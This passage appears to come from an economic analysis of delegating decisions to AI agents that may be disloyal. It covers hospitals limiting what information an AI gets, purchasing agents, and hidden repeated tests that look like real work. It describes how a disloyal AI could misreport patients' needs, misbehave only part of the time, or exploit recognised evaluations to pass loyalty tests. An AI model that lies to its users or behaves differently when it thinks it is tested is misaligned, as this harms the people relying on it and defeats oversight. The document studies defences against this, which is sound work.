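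If the attribute singles out 1% of patients, a disloyal AI can report that all of them need treatment when none do, and the hospital treats 1% of its patients unnecessarily. The AI cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 99%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which would mean that at least 49.5% of all patients did. But a loyal AI has the same limit, so the patients it can identify as needing treatment make up at most 1% of all patients.

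At what Fudenberg and Liang call the trust point, the attribute singles out a group of 25% of patients. A loyal AI might then identify everyone who needs treatment, while a disloyal one could cause the hospital to mistreat the same number. At the distrust point, the hospital gives the AI no information and treats nobody. Between these points, the possible benefit and harm grow at the same rate as the group gets larger. A hospital that weighs the best and worst cases by their probabilities should therefore choose the trust point if the AI is more likely to be loyal than disloyal, and the distrust point otherwise. A group of 1% suits a hospital that wants some benefit but must strictly limit harm.

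A disloyal AI has more room to lie when between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment. Suppose 40% need treatment and the attribute singles out a group that is also 40% of patients. A loyal AI might identify everyone who needs treatment. But a disloyal one could report that nobody in this group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do, which also totals 40%. The hospital would then treat the larger group, in which perhaps nobody needs it. The hospital can prevent this by singling out slightly less than 20% of patients. Slightly more than 80% then remain, and the AI can't claim that half of them need treatment without exceeding the known total. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point.

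| Choice | Share of patients singled out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of disloyalty is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Hedge | just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | none | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The hospital can do better if it knows something about how informative an attribute could be. In the earlier case, 25% of patients need treatment. If the AI is equally likely to be loyal or disloyal, the hospital does best with an attribute that might identify patients who certainly need treatment but cannot identify any group in which fewer than about 13% need it. A disloyal AI can still mislead the hospital, but some of the patients it picks will benefit. The hospital gains 0.018 per patient on average, whereas without this knowledge it could expect to gain nothing.

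A firm could use the same approach for purchasing. Suppose it knows that 250 of its 1,000 yearly orders should go to a premium supplier, and gives an agent data that singles out ten orders. A disloyal agent could misdirect at most those ten, but they could still be large, so the firm should leave its largest orders out of the ten.

Every AI in this model is highly skilled, so the buyer needs the probability that a skilled agent is disloyal, which is (1 − φ)/2 in the two-by-two market. In the 40% case, the buyer should trust the agent fully if φ is above 1/3, hedge if it is between 0 and 1/3, and give the agent nothing if it is negative. If the buyer believes φ is between −0.5 and 0.3, full trust is never the best choice. The limit on harm holds at any correlation. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly loyal agents and repeated decisions to future work.

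### Tests that look like real work

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proposes testing loyalty directly. The buyer gives the AI many tests that it can't distinguish from the real job and prevents it from remembering earlier ones, for example by running separate copies. The AI knows how the scheme works but not whether its current task is real.

In that case, a disloyal AI that always behaves well will pass the tests but never get what it wants in the real job, and one that always misbehaves will never get the job. Its best strategy is to misbehave some of the time, so given enough tests the buyer will almost certainly catch it, while a loyal AI will behave well every time and pass.

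The uncertainty can also improve behaviour on the job. If the buyer accepts agents that misbehave in only a small share of tests, a disloyal AI has a reason to behave well most of the time, including on real tasks. A buyer who gains enough from this good behaviour may then do better to use both loyal and disloyal agents than to identify and reject the disloyal ones.

To profit from improved behaviour on the job, the buyer has to commit in advance to its rule for accepting agents. It can catch disloyal agents without such a commitment, but only if they cannot remember earlier tests. The results still hold if an agent sees clues about whether a task is real, as long as every clue also appears regularly in tests. That may be hard to achieve with models that recognise some evaluations.

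The method also tests the AI, not the provider. A provider that receives commissions knows which purchases are real, because suppliers pay only for those. The provider could leave the agent's instructions unchanged during the tests and tell the agent to favour a supplier afterwards. To guard against this, the buyer would need to control the agent's instructions or keep mixing tests with real purchases.

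### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the buyer must know or be able to do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the agent with the highest expected value | Estimate φ on average, and the value of each type | Protection if the estimate is wrong |
| Split jobs between skilled and unskilled agents | Know how common each trait is, and the value of each type | Some expected value |
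| Use a separate menu for each trait | Know how common each trait is, and have a contract term that responds to loyalty | The option of reserving large jobs for loyal agents |
| Use a menu designed for perfect correlation | Be confident that exceptions are rare and not too harmful | Protection against skilled-disloyal agents |
| Limit the agent's information | Know how many cases need action, and the harm from each mistake | Much of what a loyal agent could achieve |
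| Run hidden, repeated tests | Make tests look real and control the agent's memory | The cost of the tests |

Measuring loyalty removes most of the need to know φ. If the buyer uses the second section's perfect loyalty test and hires an unskilled agent whenever a skilled one fails, its expected value before the cost of the test is

10 × (1 + φ)/2 + (5 − φ) × (1 − φ)/2 = 7.5 + 2φ + φ²/2.

The buyer's value with the test is lowest when the correlation φ is −1, where it equals 6. Without the test, the buyer could guarantee only 5.2, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.8 per job for the test even if it knows nothing about the correlation. If it is confident that φ is at least −0.5, the guaranteed value with the test rises to about 6.6, and it should be willing to pay up to about 1.4 per job.
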